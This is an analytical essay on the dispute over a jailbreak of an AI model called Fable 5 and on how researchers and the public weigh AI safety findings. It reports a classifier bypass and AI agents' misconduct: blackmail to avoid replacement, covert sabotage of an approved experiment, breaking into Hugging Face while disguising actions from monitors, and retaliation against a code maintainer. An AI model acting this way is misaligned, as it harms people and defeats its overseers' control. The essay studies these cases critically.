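Amazon has said almost nothing. Its spokesperson told Axios that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it doesn't share the details. According to ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*, Jassy raised general concerns about advanced models. Amazon has therefore not publicly claimed that Fable was unusually dangerous. In *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos*, an interview with Hendrix (2026), Stamos defended the research as the kind of testing that a company hosting someone else's model should do.

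Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow and said other public models could do the same work. It argued that new releases would essentially stop if the government applied this standard to every developer. Anthropic had a commercial reason to play down the finding. Sacks was not neutral either. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) points out that he had repeatedly clashed with the company and accused it of fear-mongering.

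In much of the argument, people mixed up four questions: whether a safeguard failed, how widely it failed, whether attackers gained anything they could not get from other models, and what harm would follow.

### Whether the safeguard failed

Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones get through. It calls these extra refusals a safety margin, and made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Anthropic says Amazon's method got Fable to do something inside that margin, meaning something probably harmless that the classifiers are set to block.

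Moussouris denies that this was a bypass, because defenders need models to find and repair flaws, and thezvi says there was no jailbreak. They are right that the output was useful for defence, but Fable had refused a direct request for a security review, so the safeguard did not work as Anthropic intended. Stamos more accurately says that Amazon got past a protection that other models don't have.

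A failed safeguard can matter even if it does no harm the first time. thezvi compares this argument to worrying about a bear that gets out of its cage and eats only two flowers. He accepts the argument in many other cases but rejects it here, because he thinks nothing went wrong. The argument would apply if the same method could have got Fable to do something dangerous.

### How widely it failed

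Stamos says Amazon got Fable to find individual flaws and write individual pieces of proof-of-concept code. He told Axios that Amazon did not claim Fable could search the entire Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, for security bugs (*Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model*, 2026). He said Amazon also did not claim to have made Fable link several exploits into a complete attack, which Mythos can do without help.

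Before the launch, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and others tested Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours in total. Anthropic says none of them found a universal jailbreak. FAR.AI's automated search found none either, but it probably tested the version released in July.

"Narrow" is therefore a fair description of what Amazon demonstrated, though it may not describe everything the method could do. The public accounts omit how many programs or attempts there were and whether the researchers tried the same prompting on harder tasks. A few more days of testing might have extended the jailbreak or shown that it went no further.

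### Whether attackers gained anything new

Anthropic tested other models on the examples in Amazon's report. It says many less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could also produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic names eight, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

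If these results are right, the particular output that alarmed the government gave attackers no uplift. But Anthropic did not publish the prompts, the number of attempts, or the amount of help each model received. Readers therefore can't tell whether a model that "could" find a flaw does so once in 50 attempts or every time.

The test was also too easy to show what Fable might do on harder code, because a test that every model passes can't distinguish the strongest from the weakest. Some of the flaws were already public, so the models may have read about them in training. Anthropic's comparison is good evidence that Amazon had not demonstrated Mythos-level hacking, but much weaker evidence that Amazon's method could never have unlocked it.

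### What harm would follow

A model must find a flaw before repairing it, so an attacker could learn from the repair where the flaw was. Proof-of-concept code can also help both attackers break in and security teams check their defences. The harm depends on who uses the method, whether they could have used another model, and whether defenders repair the flaw first. No party has published evidence of an attack that used Amazon's method.

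Suspending the models also had drawbacks. Security teams lost access for over two weeks, while attackers could still use other models. Stamos argues that the order also made American AI look unreliable to foreign customers. These drawbacks are plausible, but nobody has measured how many flaws went unrepaired because of the suspension.

### The new classifier and its cost

Anthropic trained a new classifier and says it blocks the specific method in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases, but did not say how many cases it tested. When a request is blocked, Fable notifies the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8. A persistent user might still get through, but Anthropic says the few answers the classifier misses are not detailed enough to help an attacker.

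The 99% figure also applies only to the reported method. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* notes that Fable can still find the flaws and that the classifier does nothing about undiscovered methods. An attacker could also adapt the prompts to the new classifier.

Anthropic admits that the classifier flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often, but gives no figure for this. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* reports that Fable solved 54.8% of the tasks in APEX-SWE, a software engineering benchmark, on the first attempt, about 10 points below its June score. Opus 4.8 scored 45.3%, so the drop cut Fable's lead over it roughly in half. Mercor links the drop to the new classifier, and found almost no change on professional tasks that involve less coding.

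Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour without weakening the model for defence. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she says this is what happened. Mercor's result supports her claim that the fix weakened the model for defence. Whether the fix is meaningful depends on its aim. It may block this method very well but do little to stop attackers, who can use other models.

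### What outsiders have checked

| Claim | Who makes it | Outside evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting led Fable to identify flaws after it had refused a security review | Amazon's researchers | Moussouris read the report but describes no rerun of her own |
| Other models produce the same output | Anthropic | The open letter's signatories agree from experience, but had not seen the report |
| The new classifier blocks over 99% of attempts | Anthropic | A government centre tested the new safeguards, but Anthropic quotes no rate from it |
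| The classifier causes more false alarms | Anthropic | Mercor's lower coding score is consistent with this |
| The jailbreak opened the way to Mythos's capabilities | Sacks | The government has published no test results |

Anthropic reports that the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which had imposed the controls, so it had no obvious reason to flatter Anthropic. But this is Anthropic's summary of CAISI's view, and strong safeguards can still have the weakness that Amazon found.

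Anthropic responded to the dispute by proposing a shared severity scale and opening a programme for reporting jailbreaks of Fable 5. Neither can establish how the June version would have handled harder code.

### A test that would have settled the capability question

thezvi proposed a simple experiment. Testers would take valuable real code that still contained a flaw which Mythos had found and exploited, but which Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not. Someone who did not know where the flaw was would try to exploit it with Fable, using Amazon's method, and others would try with the two older models.

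This is the right idea because it uses code hard enough to reveal differences between the models. A convincing version would also need to specify the following details.

| Part of the test | Specification | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Code | The same 40 programs for every model, with flaws that are not public, plus some programs with no known flaws | Models may remember published flaws, and the extra programs reveal false alarms |
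| Models | Fable 5 with Amazon's method, Mythos 5, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 | Mythos shows how much capability the safeguards are holding back |
| Operators | People of similar skill, with equal time and no hints | Amazon's method included manual steps, so a skilled operator might explain part of the result |
| Attempts | Ten per program, with equal computing budgets and complete logs | More attempts raise the success rate, and logs show whether Fable or Opus 4.8 answered |
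| Grading | At least two experts who do not know which model produced each result | A grader might expect more from Mythos or Fable |

The graders would decide whether each flaw was real, whether the exploit worked, and how much work an attacker would still have to do. Testers should publish the success rates for one attempt and for ten. With 40 programs per model, testers would have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 20% and 50%. Detecting a difference between 20% and 30% would take about 290 programs per model. The testers would also need to warn the programs' maintainers first and control who could see the code.

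If Fable did no better than Opus 4.8 while Mythos did much better, Anthropic would be right that the method exposed no special capability. If Fable came close to Mythos, Sacks's alarm would look justified. If Mythos did no better than the older models, the programs were probably too easy, or Mythos was less exceptional than Anthropic and the government believed.

The suspension made such a test harder to run, because most outsiders could no longer use Fable. The order also covered foreign testers, such as the UK AI Security Institute.

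### What would remain a political decision

Even with a perfect test, officials would have to decide how much extra help for attackers to accept in return for better tools for defenders. Two officials could agree that Fable raised an attacker's success rate from 20% to 25% and still disagree about whether to withdraw it.

Someone also has to decide what to do before the results arrive. thezvi thinks the government needs the power to take a model offline in an emergency, and that Anthropic should have complied first and argued afterwards, although he considers the government's case nonsense. Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a transparent process set in law. Senator Mark Warner also called for clear rules in CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*.

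Stamos contrasts the order with the grounding of an aircraft. When regulators ground a Boeing plane, Boeing knows which rule it broke and what it must do before the plane can fly again, whereas Anthropic had no written standard to meet. The government could have kept its emergency power and still addressed this complaint by giving Anthropic the evidence, setting an expiry date for the suspension, and stating which test result would end it sooner.

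## How researchers, companies and the public respond to findings

The US government suspended Claude Fable 5 over a report that very few people had read, so officials sometimes act on evidence that outsiders cannot check. It is less clear whether people are more likely to believe a finding, or act on it, when researchers reveal their methods and others reproduce the result. Psychologists have run experiments on belief, but these concern trust in psychology and in science generally, so they are only indirect evidence about how people respond to AI flaws.

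### Experiments on trust

Wingen's *Replicability, Open Science, and a Pandemic* (2022) reports five online studies that he first published with Berkessel and Englich in 2020. Participants from Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, read about a project that had repeated 100 psychology studies. In the first study, 271 people guessed how many of the 100 results had held up. Their average guess was 61, but the true figure was between a third and a half of them. People who guessed higher tended to trust psychologists more (a correlation of 0.33).

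In the other four studies, Wingen and his colleagues told people how many results had been replicated, then measured their trust in the psychological science community on a scale from 1 to 7. The effect size, d, is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers.

| Participants in the study | What the two groups read | Average trust | d |
|---|---|---|---|
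| 269 | 39 results held up, or 83 did | 4.63 and 5.26 | 0.49 |
| 297 | 39 held up, or 83 did | 4.66 and 5.27 | 0.48 |
| 297 (same study) | 39 held up, without or with news that psychology has become more open | 4.66 and 4.80 | 0.11, not significant |
| 283 | 39 held up because of bad research practices, or because of hidden factors | 4.45 and 4.80 | 0.31 |
| 278 | 39 held up, then reforms failed (41) or worked (83) | 4.32 and 4.54 | 0.19, not significant |

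An effect of 0.49 is moderate. If one person were picked at random from each group, the one who had read the better news would express more trust about 64% of the time. The loss of trust appeared in two separate experiments, so it is fairly well established for this kind of participant. The evidence on repairing trust is weaker. News about open methods may have no effect, or the study may have had too few participants to detect a small one. It had about 100 people per group, and reliably detecting an effect of 0.11 would take about 1,000.

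In a 2020 experiment by Hendriks and colleagues, cited by Mede, people who learned that a study had failed to replicate rated it as less credible and its authors as less trustworthy.

Evidence that open methods increase public trust is mixed. *Dataset for* (Rosman, Bosnjak and colleagues, 2022), an article on open science and public trust, describes a survey of 504 Germans and an experiment with 588. Most people in the survey said that open practices increased their trust in scientists. The effects were less consistent in the experiment, where people read descriptions of research that did or did not mention such practices. Rosman and colleagues also tested whether openness could offset the distrust that private funding may cause, and found no evidence that it did. If the same holds for AI security, a developer that publishes its code may still face suspicion because it is a company.

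Other experiments disagree about whether openness helps:

- *Do Open-Science Badges Increase Trust in Scientists* (2022) reports three experiments with 270 student teachers, 250 social scientists and 257 members of the public. Badges for open practices influenced trust in all three groups.
- *The societal impact of Open Science*, a review, cites experiments by Song and colleagues in which Americans found open research and its authors more credible.
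- A talk at SIPS (2025), a psychology conference, described a survey of 276 Austrians. A short introduction to open science did not make them trust findings from open studies more.
- *The “Replication Crisis” and Trust in Psychological Science* describes an experiment with 390 people that replaced the usual short text with a full explanation. A video about the crisis and the reforms increased trust in researchers and current findings, but lowered trust in older findings.

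News of reform can even reduce trust. *No harm in being self-corrective* discusses a study in which people trusted psychology less after they learned about proposed reforms, possibly because they were surprised that researchers were not already doing what was proposed. A vendor that announces it will now test its assistant against hostile emails could get the same reaction.

*Signaling the trustworthiness of science* reports a 2019 telephone survey of 1,253 American adults. In it, 68% said that open data and methods matter when they decide whether to believe a finding, and 55% said the same of peer review. The response rate was 7%. It is also easy to tell an interviewer that transparency matters, and what people say they value is a poor guide to what changes their minds.

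These studies suggest that a failed replication reduces belief in a finding more reliably than open methods increase it. This may not fully apply to AI security. The participants only rated their trust, whereas a security team has to decide whether to spend a week on a repair. Most participants also could not have used the open data, while an engineer can run published code.

A more direct test would be to give security staff the same report on the office assistant, tell a random half of them that an independent laboratory had reproduced the leak, and record how many in each group chose to restrict the assistant. The experimenters would need about 65 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as 0.49 on a rating of belief. For an effect of 0.11, they would need about 1,300 in each group.

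### Three cases with different evidence

Recent cases show how outsiders responded when given different amounts of evidence. They cannot establish that the evidence caused the responses, because the findings also differed in subject, seriousness and timing.

| | Agentic misalignment study, 2025 | Espionage report, November 2025 | Hugging Face breach, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released to the public | Results, code and supplementary material | A written account | OpenAI's technical report and an outside investigation |
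| What outsiders could check | Whether models behave the same way in the same scenario | Very little without Anthropic's or the victims' records | Three investigators could compare agents' messages with their transcripts |
| What stayed uncertain | How often models would do this in real use | Who the attackers were, and how much the model had done for them | How training produced the behaviour, and whether OpenAI's repairs would work |

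### The blackmail scenario

In 2025 Anthropic published experiments on agentic misalignment, its term for AI agents taking harmful actions against the wishes of the people they work for. The best-known scenario first appeared in the Claude 4 system card. The model acts as a company's assistant and reads emails implying that a new system will soon replace it. Other emails reveal that the engineer in charge of the replacement is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 often threatened to expose the affair.

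In *Agentic Misalignment*, Willison called the blackmail one of the system card's most entertaining details and noted how much media attention it attracted. The full study covered 16 models from several companies, and its scenarios also included corporate espionage and information leaks, but people still mostly remember the blackmail.

Summerfield and colleagues at UK AISI used this study as one of their examples when they compared work on AI scheming with the ape-language experiments. They complained that the field relied on anecdotes, often lacked control conditions, had no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and described models in language that implied human intentions. They say that not every complaint applies to every paper.

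Critics mainly object that the designers of the blackmail scenario built a path to blackmail and closed off the alternatives. The designers conceded in the study's supplementary material that the scenario ruled out other ways for the model to reach its goal and put strong pressure on it. The result shows that models can produce blackmail, but it provides little evidence of how often they would do so in an ordinary office.

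Summerfield and colleagues suggest testing whether a frightening story makes an ordinary result look sinister. For example, researchers could tell a model to recommend one dessert and also tell it that another is better. Wavering between the two is unlikely to alarm anyone, but it may have the same structure as wavering between finishing a task and shutting down.

They also describe how retellings of a finding can leave out a caveat. GPT-4's system card reported that the model had tried to deceive a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, into solving a test meant to block bots. A *New York Times* article about how AI could destroy humanity repeated the story. Later accounts often omitted that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and operated the website for the model.

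The best reply to these criticisms is that a worst case matters even if it is rare. Summerfield and colleagues accept that anecdotes can reveal worst cases, but say researchers still have to find out whether the behaviour recurs. They compare a single anecdote to a tennis player wrongly calling one serve out. Spectators need to see more calls before they can tell whether the player is cheating or made a mistake.

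Anthropic had released its code, so other people could check whether the blackmail recurred. Inspect Evals' *Agentic Misalignment* is a version of the test for Inspect, UK AISI's evaluation software. Its documentation compares the published rates with those from reruns of ten attempts each.

| Model and set-up | Published rate of harmful behaviour | Rate in the rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, default scenario | 96% | 90% |
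| Claude Opus 4, no assigned goal | 86% | 80% |
| GPT-4.1, default scenario | 80% | 60% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, default scenario | 65% | 30% |
| GPT-4o, default scenario | 15% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4, leaking information without the threat of replacement | 57% | 100% |

The main result for Claude Opus 4 held up. Ten attempts are too few to draw conclusions from most of the differences. If GPT-4o's true rate were 15%, for instance, it would show no harmful behaviour in ten attempts about 20% of the time. The differences for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and for leaking are harder to attribute to chance. If the published rates were exact, chance would produce a result as low as Sonnet's about 3% of the time, and ten leaks out of ten only about 0.4% of the time. The software or settings may have changed.

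The second row, which bears on one of the criticisms, shows that Claude Opus 4 behaved harmfully in most attempts even without an assigned goal, so obedience to a goal cannot explain the whole result. But the model still faced replacement, and the scenario still presented blackmail as a way out. Rerunning the same scenario cannot resolve the objection that it was contrived, though critics can use the public code to write a less contrived one.

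*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, a later study by some of the same researchers (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), addresses several of these complaints. The team, which includes a researcher who works at UK AISI, published the transcripts of all its experiments, ran each scenario 20 times per model and gave confidence intervals. In one scenario, an AI laboratory's research agent objects to an experiment that its managers have approved. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of 20 runs (95% confidence interval 34% to 74%). Only one of the 11 other models acted covertly, in a single run.

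Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking models by these rates. They had searched for striking failures and adjusted this scenario using certain models, especially Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. In 12 of its 20 runs, Gemini's output also mentioned that it might be in a test. The earlier criticism may have led to better reporting, but the researchers do not say so.

Since the original finding, Anthropic has reported substantial progress in reducing misaligned behaviour in the blackmail tests, according to Lynch and colleagues. The improvement may be real, or it may be partly due to the model having learned to recognise a famous scenario.

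### The espionage report

On 13 November 2025 Anthropic announced that it had disrupted a spying campaign in which attackers used its models to break into other organisations' systems. Its report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company had detected in mid-September. The attackers targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies.

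CyberScoop found that some security specialists thought the report confirmed their fears about AI-enabled hacking, while others thought it gave a misleading picture. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that it contained no indicators of compromise, which are traces such as network addresses or the fingerprints of malicious files that defenders can look for in their own records. He also said that the attackers' techniques were off-the-shelf and that outsiders had little opportunity to verify the account.

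With such indicators, another company could have searched its logs and perhaps found the same attackers. That would have helped it defend itself and provided independent evidence for Anthropic's account. Without them, the public had to take Anthropic's word. An SC Media commentator similarly criticized the attribution to China, because Anthropic expressed "high confidence" without explaining its method and no government intelligence agency had publicly confirmed it. The commentator accepted that the attribution could still be correct.

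There are plausible reasons to withhold indicators. Attackers who read a public report may change the servers and files it identifies. Indicators can also reveal who the victims were. A company can avoid both problems by sending the details privately to people who need them. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a later threat report, describes the company's practice as sharing intelligence with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate". Private sharing may protect potential victims just as well, but it doesn't let readers of the public report check the claim. SC Media's commentator also suggested a legitimate reason for the two-month delay, which is that Anthropic may have needed time to coordinate with those affected.

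On 26 November, without waiting for outside confirmation, the House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) asked Anthropic to testify at a hearing on 17 December. The committee took its description of the campaign from Anthropic's report. Acting this quickly was reasonable because an invitation to testify has few downsides and lets politicians ask for evidence. New restrictions or sanctions based on the same report would have been harder to defend.

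### The outside investigation of the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI held nearly all the evidence of what the agents had done and why, but it also had the most to lose from an unflattering account. It published a technical report on 26 August, and three outsiders published their own findings the same day. Two were staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and the third was the chief scientist of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control them.

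Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, explain what OpenAI allowed them to see.

| Subject | What the investigators could do | What they could not do |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Spend six days at OpenAI, in three visits | Investigate events outside 26 June to 13 July |
| Questions | Answer seven agreed questions about the agents' actions and reasoning | Assess OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its planned repairs |
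| Records | Analyse about 1.2 million message-board entries and 1,300 transcripts, and request more | Search OpenAI's systems directly |
| People and models | Question nine OpenAI researchers, and use GPT-5.6 Sol for analysis | Query the unreleased model behind about 95% of the agents |
| Publication | Describe the scope and terms of their work | Publish other confidential information that OpenAI wanted to redact |

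The investigators took no payment, although OpenAI supplied roughly $400,000 in computing credits for the analysis. They said that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted. One noted redaction covers how OpenAI trained and used the unreleased model, details that would matter to anyone trying to find the cause.

Their main contribution was an independent account of the agents' behaviour and motives. They estimated how many agents had taken part and concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how an automated test would score them. They also found that the agents had disguised some of their actions in about 7% of the transcripts. Every case they found was a small trial, but they might have missed more skilful disguises, which matters to anyone who relies on such transcripts as evidence.

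OpenAI first planned a two-day visit, but the investigators returned for more, and they say each return visit led them to expand and revise their report significantly. On the first two visits they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the third, OpenAI supplied almost 1,200, selected with a simple search for agents that had used the message board. The investigators then took 100 random messages, looked for the agents that had sent them, and estimated that their transcripts covered agents responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity.

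Wijk and colleagues acknowledge another weakness, which is that they had GPT-5.6 Sol do much of the analysis because there was too much material for three people to read. The same model ran about 5% of the agents under investigation. It made mistakes that they took some time to notice, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. They found no case of it lying to them but doubt that they would have caught one.

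OpenAI drew partly on their work, but they did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not set out to confirm its claims in their own. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes what METR thinks a full inquiry should cover, including whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's countermeasures would work. METR expects such an inquiry to take weeks or months.

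Some readers thought OpenAI had received too much credit. In a comment on the forum version of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, one reader criticised the "extremely restrictive terms" and called for access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, the American agency that investigates plane crashes. The reader wanted the law to require such access after serious incidents if companies would not agree to it. The agency does not need an airline's permission to publish its conclusions, whereas METR and Redwood depended on OpenAI's cooperation, which a company with more to hide could refuse.

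Rai reports that OpenAI says it has responded to the breach by isolating its agents more strongly, tightening limits on internet access and increasing monitoring. The company would probably have done most of this without outside investigators, since the breach had already shown that its controls were inadequate.

Anthropic faced a demand for similar evidence after it disclosed several security incidents involving its own models in July. Greg Casar, a member of Congress, wrote to the company on 10 August to ask for its logs. In a second letter, Casar (2026) called the reply insufficient because the company had not released the logs. He also asked how often in the past year an internally deployed model had acted outside its authorised environment.

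### Too many reports to read

The first person to judge most findings is an employee with a queue of other reports. Google has seen a fifteenfold rise in duplicate reports to its bug bounty since 2023. The average report has also become three times as long. Google attributes this to AI agents, which now look for flaws and write the reports. If duplicates have lengthened as much as the average report, staff have about 45 times as much duplicate text to deal with.

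A duplicate report may describe a real flaw that someone else has already reported, but staff still have to read at least part of it to recognize it as a duplicate. Google's announcement gives no figure for false reports.

A flood of reports can also make scepticism reasonable. Suppose the office assistant's vendor used to receive 50 reports a month, ten of which described real flaws it did not know about. If it now receives 400, of which 20 describe such flaws, it has twice as much to gain from reading them. But the chance that a given report is useful has fallen from 20% to 5%, and spending an hour on each would take 400 hours instead of 50. Staff will probably start skimming. A polished explanation no longer shows that the author made an effort, because a model can write one in seconds. A short report should be more convincing if it includes an email that staff can send to a test mailbox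 to check the claim.

Maintainers of open-source software have fewer people to share this work. Lynch and colleagues describe an autonomous AI agent that submitted a code change to matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing charts. When a maintainer rejected the change, the agent published a personal attack on him to pressure him into changing his mind. Maintainers spend time reviewing agents' submissions, and this case shows that they can also face retaliation for rejecting them. However, the submission was not a security report, and one case does not show that such attacks are common.

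### Who benefits from attention

The people who publish and repeat findings have their own interests, and finders want credit, payment or customers. Hacktron AI, a security start-up, used Claude to find flaws in OpenAI's systems through OpenAI's bug bounty. According to Rai, its researchers reached an employee's ChatGPT account and OpenAI's private code. They proved they had access by submitting a proposed change to the code, and did not explore sensitive material. The story was good publicity for Hacktron, but that gave OpenAI no reason to doubt the finding, because it could see the proposed change in its own records. OpenAI fixed the flaws.

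Researchers who worry about AI may also read too much into ambiguous behaviour. Summerfield and colleagues think this is a risk in research on scheming, where a small, close-knit group has written most of the papers, but they do not measure the bias. Sceptics may likewise be too quick to dismiss a result that threatens their position.

Developers have reasons both to publicise and to play down failures. A report of misuse can make a company look vigilant and its model look powerful. Semafor's *Cybercrime as marketing material works for Anthropic* notes that Anthropic presented an earlier set of attacks in a blog post and a 38-minute video. It also cites Australian academics who warn that vague or repetitive disclosures can make consumers sceptical. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* reports that Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher and advocate of open models,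 accused Anthropic of using dubious studies to frighten people so that regulators will eliminate open models.

LeCun's accusation is about motive, and a company can benefit from a true report as easily as from a false one. Anthropic's incentive to publicise the espionage campaign is a good reason to want the missing indicators, but it is not evidence that the campaign never happened. Treating every disclosure as marketing would also mean criticising developers that report misuse while sparing those that keep quiet about it.

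Journalists need a story that readers can follow, and a model that threatens to expose an affair is easier to describe than a comparison of 16 models. The example can be accurate and still leave readers with a false idea of how often models behave this way. Readers can also misjudge the scientific status of the research. Summerfield and colleagues found no formal peer review of any of the main papers they examined as evidence of scheming. In Wingen's later experiments, people gave less credence to preprints, which are papers released before peer review, than to reviewed articles, but only when they had read a short explanation of the difference. A reporter could add that explanation in two sentences and use a third to state how many times the researchers ran the test.
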